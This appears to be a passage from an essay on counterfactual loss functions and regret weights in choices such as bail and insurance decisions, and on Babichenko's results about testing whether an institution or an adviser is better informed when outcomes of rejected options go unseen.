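With three options, a counterfactual loss can express something that no ordinary loss can. In an example by Koch and Imai, a judge can release, supervise or detain a defendant. Of every 100 defendants, 40 would commit no crime if released and 45 would commit none if supervised. Detention prevents all crime. Supervising one person counts as a loss equal to 0.03 crimes, and detaining one counts as 0.3. The judge also adds a regret of r for each milder option under which a detained person would have committed no crime, and a tenth of r for supervising someone who would have committed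 none if released.

| Total loss per 100 defendants | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Supervise | 58 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| Detain | 30 | 64 | 81 |

The best choice changes from detention to supervision to release as regret increases. Because this loss only adds up separate outcomes, data can determine it. An insurer could use the same structure to choose between approving a request, asking for more records and denying it.

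### Whether unequal weights are coherent

Some statisticians consider it irrational to weigh causing harm differently from failing to prevent it. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine a person who must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death at Russian roulette. If the two gambles are independent, the safer one saves him in 6 of 42 cases where the other would have killed him, and the riskier one saves him in 5 of 42. If a life saved by the safer gamble counts only half, its 6 becomes 3, which is less than 5, and he should choose the gamble more likely to kill him.

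Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense elsewhere. Suppose five-sixths of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and six-sevenths if given cash bail. Because bail is coercive, a judge might reasonably give less weight to the rearrests it prevents than to those it causes, and so prefer release. Here, unequal weights count against the cautious option. The result still depends on assuming independence. If bail never caused a rearrest, it would prevent one for every 42 defendants, and the same weights would favour bail.

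Other critics point out that such preferences can be circular. Suppose option A has possible payoffs of 2, 4 or 9, option B of 1, 6 or 8, and option C of 3, 5 or 7, with each option's payoffs equally likely. Someone who always picks the option more likely to have the higher payoff will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Koch and colleagues accept that this can happen when people rank options by their payoffs. They prove that the preferences are consistent if people instead rank whole situations, including the payoff each rejected option would have had.

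Their proof answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't show which weights are right. An institution that uses such weights should also avoid choosing among three rules by comparing them in pairs.

### Testing an institution against an adviser

A regulator might try to avoid the missing outcomes by asking instead whether the institution knows more than its critics. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser who proposes alternatives. An observer sees both parties' choices, but only the outcomes of the decision-maker's choices. One party knows everything the other knows, plus something useful, and the observer has to work out which party that is.

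If both parties give their best judgement, the observer may be unable to tell which is better informed. In one of Babichenko's examples, approval is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50%. Both parties reject a third of cases and approve another third, of which 80% succeed. In the remaining third, the decision-maker rejects and the adviser would approve. The observer sees the same records whether the adviser is better informed, in which case 80% of these disputed cases would have succeeded, or the decision-maker is, in which case only 40% would have.

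Testing whether the decision-maker or the adviser is better informed becomes possible when both care only about winning the test and choose at the same time. Babichenko's test rewards the decision-maker for matching the adviser and penalises it for differing, in proportion to the outcome. But this encourages bad decisions. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, the decision-maker chooses the better option only 10% of the time. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test based on average scores can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the achievable benefit, and tossing a coin would achieve half.

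When the parties choose in turn whether to accept or reject a case, a scoring test can work only if the adviser goes first. The decision-maker scores nothing for rejecting a case. If it approves one, it gains if the adviser turns out to be wrong and loses if the adviser turns out to be right. In Babichenko's proof, a better-informed decision-maker wins by approving only the cases where it believes the adviser is mistaken. To win the test this way, a lender would have to make bad loans that the adviser had recommended and wrongly deny loans that both of them correctly judged to be good.

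If the decision-maker acts before hearing from the adviser, no scoring test works, because an adviser who knows that a rejection was a mistake can't prove it. Critics of a cautious default are usually in this position, since they respond to denials that the institution has already made.

Changing the rules can solve some of these problems. An observer could ask both parties to forecast the outcomes of the decisions actually made, then compare their accuracy. The parties could also take turns making decisions, so that the adviser's approvals produce outcomes too. When both parties choose at the same time, the observer could run the test on a tiny share of cases and reward good outcomes in the rest.

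All these results assume that one party knows everything the other knows. In practice, an insurer may know more about treatments in general while the doctor knows more about the patient. Even two equally well-informed parties could disagree about a default because one puts the harm of a wrongful denial at $2,000 and the other at $12,000, and testing their knowledge would not settle that disagreement.
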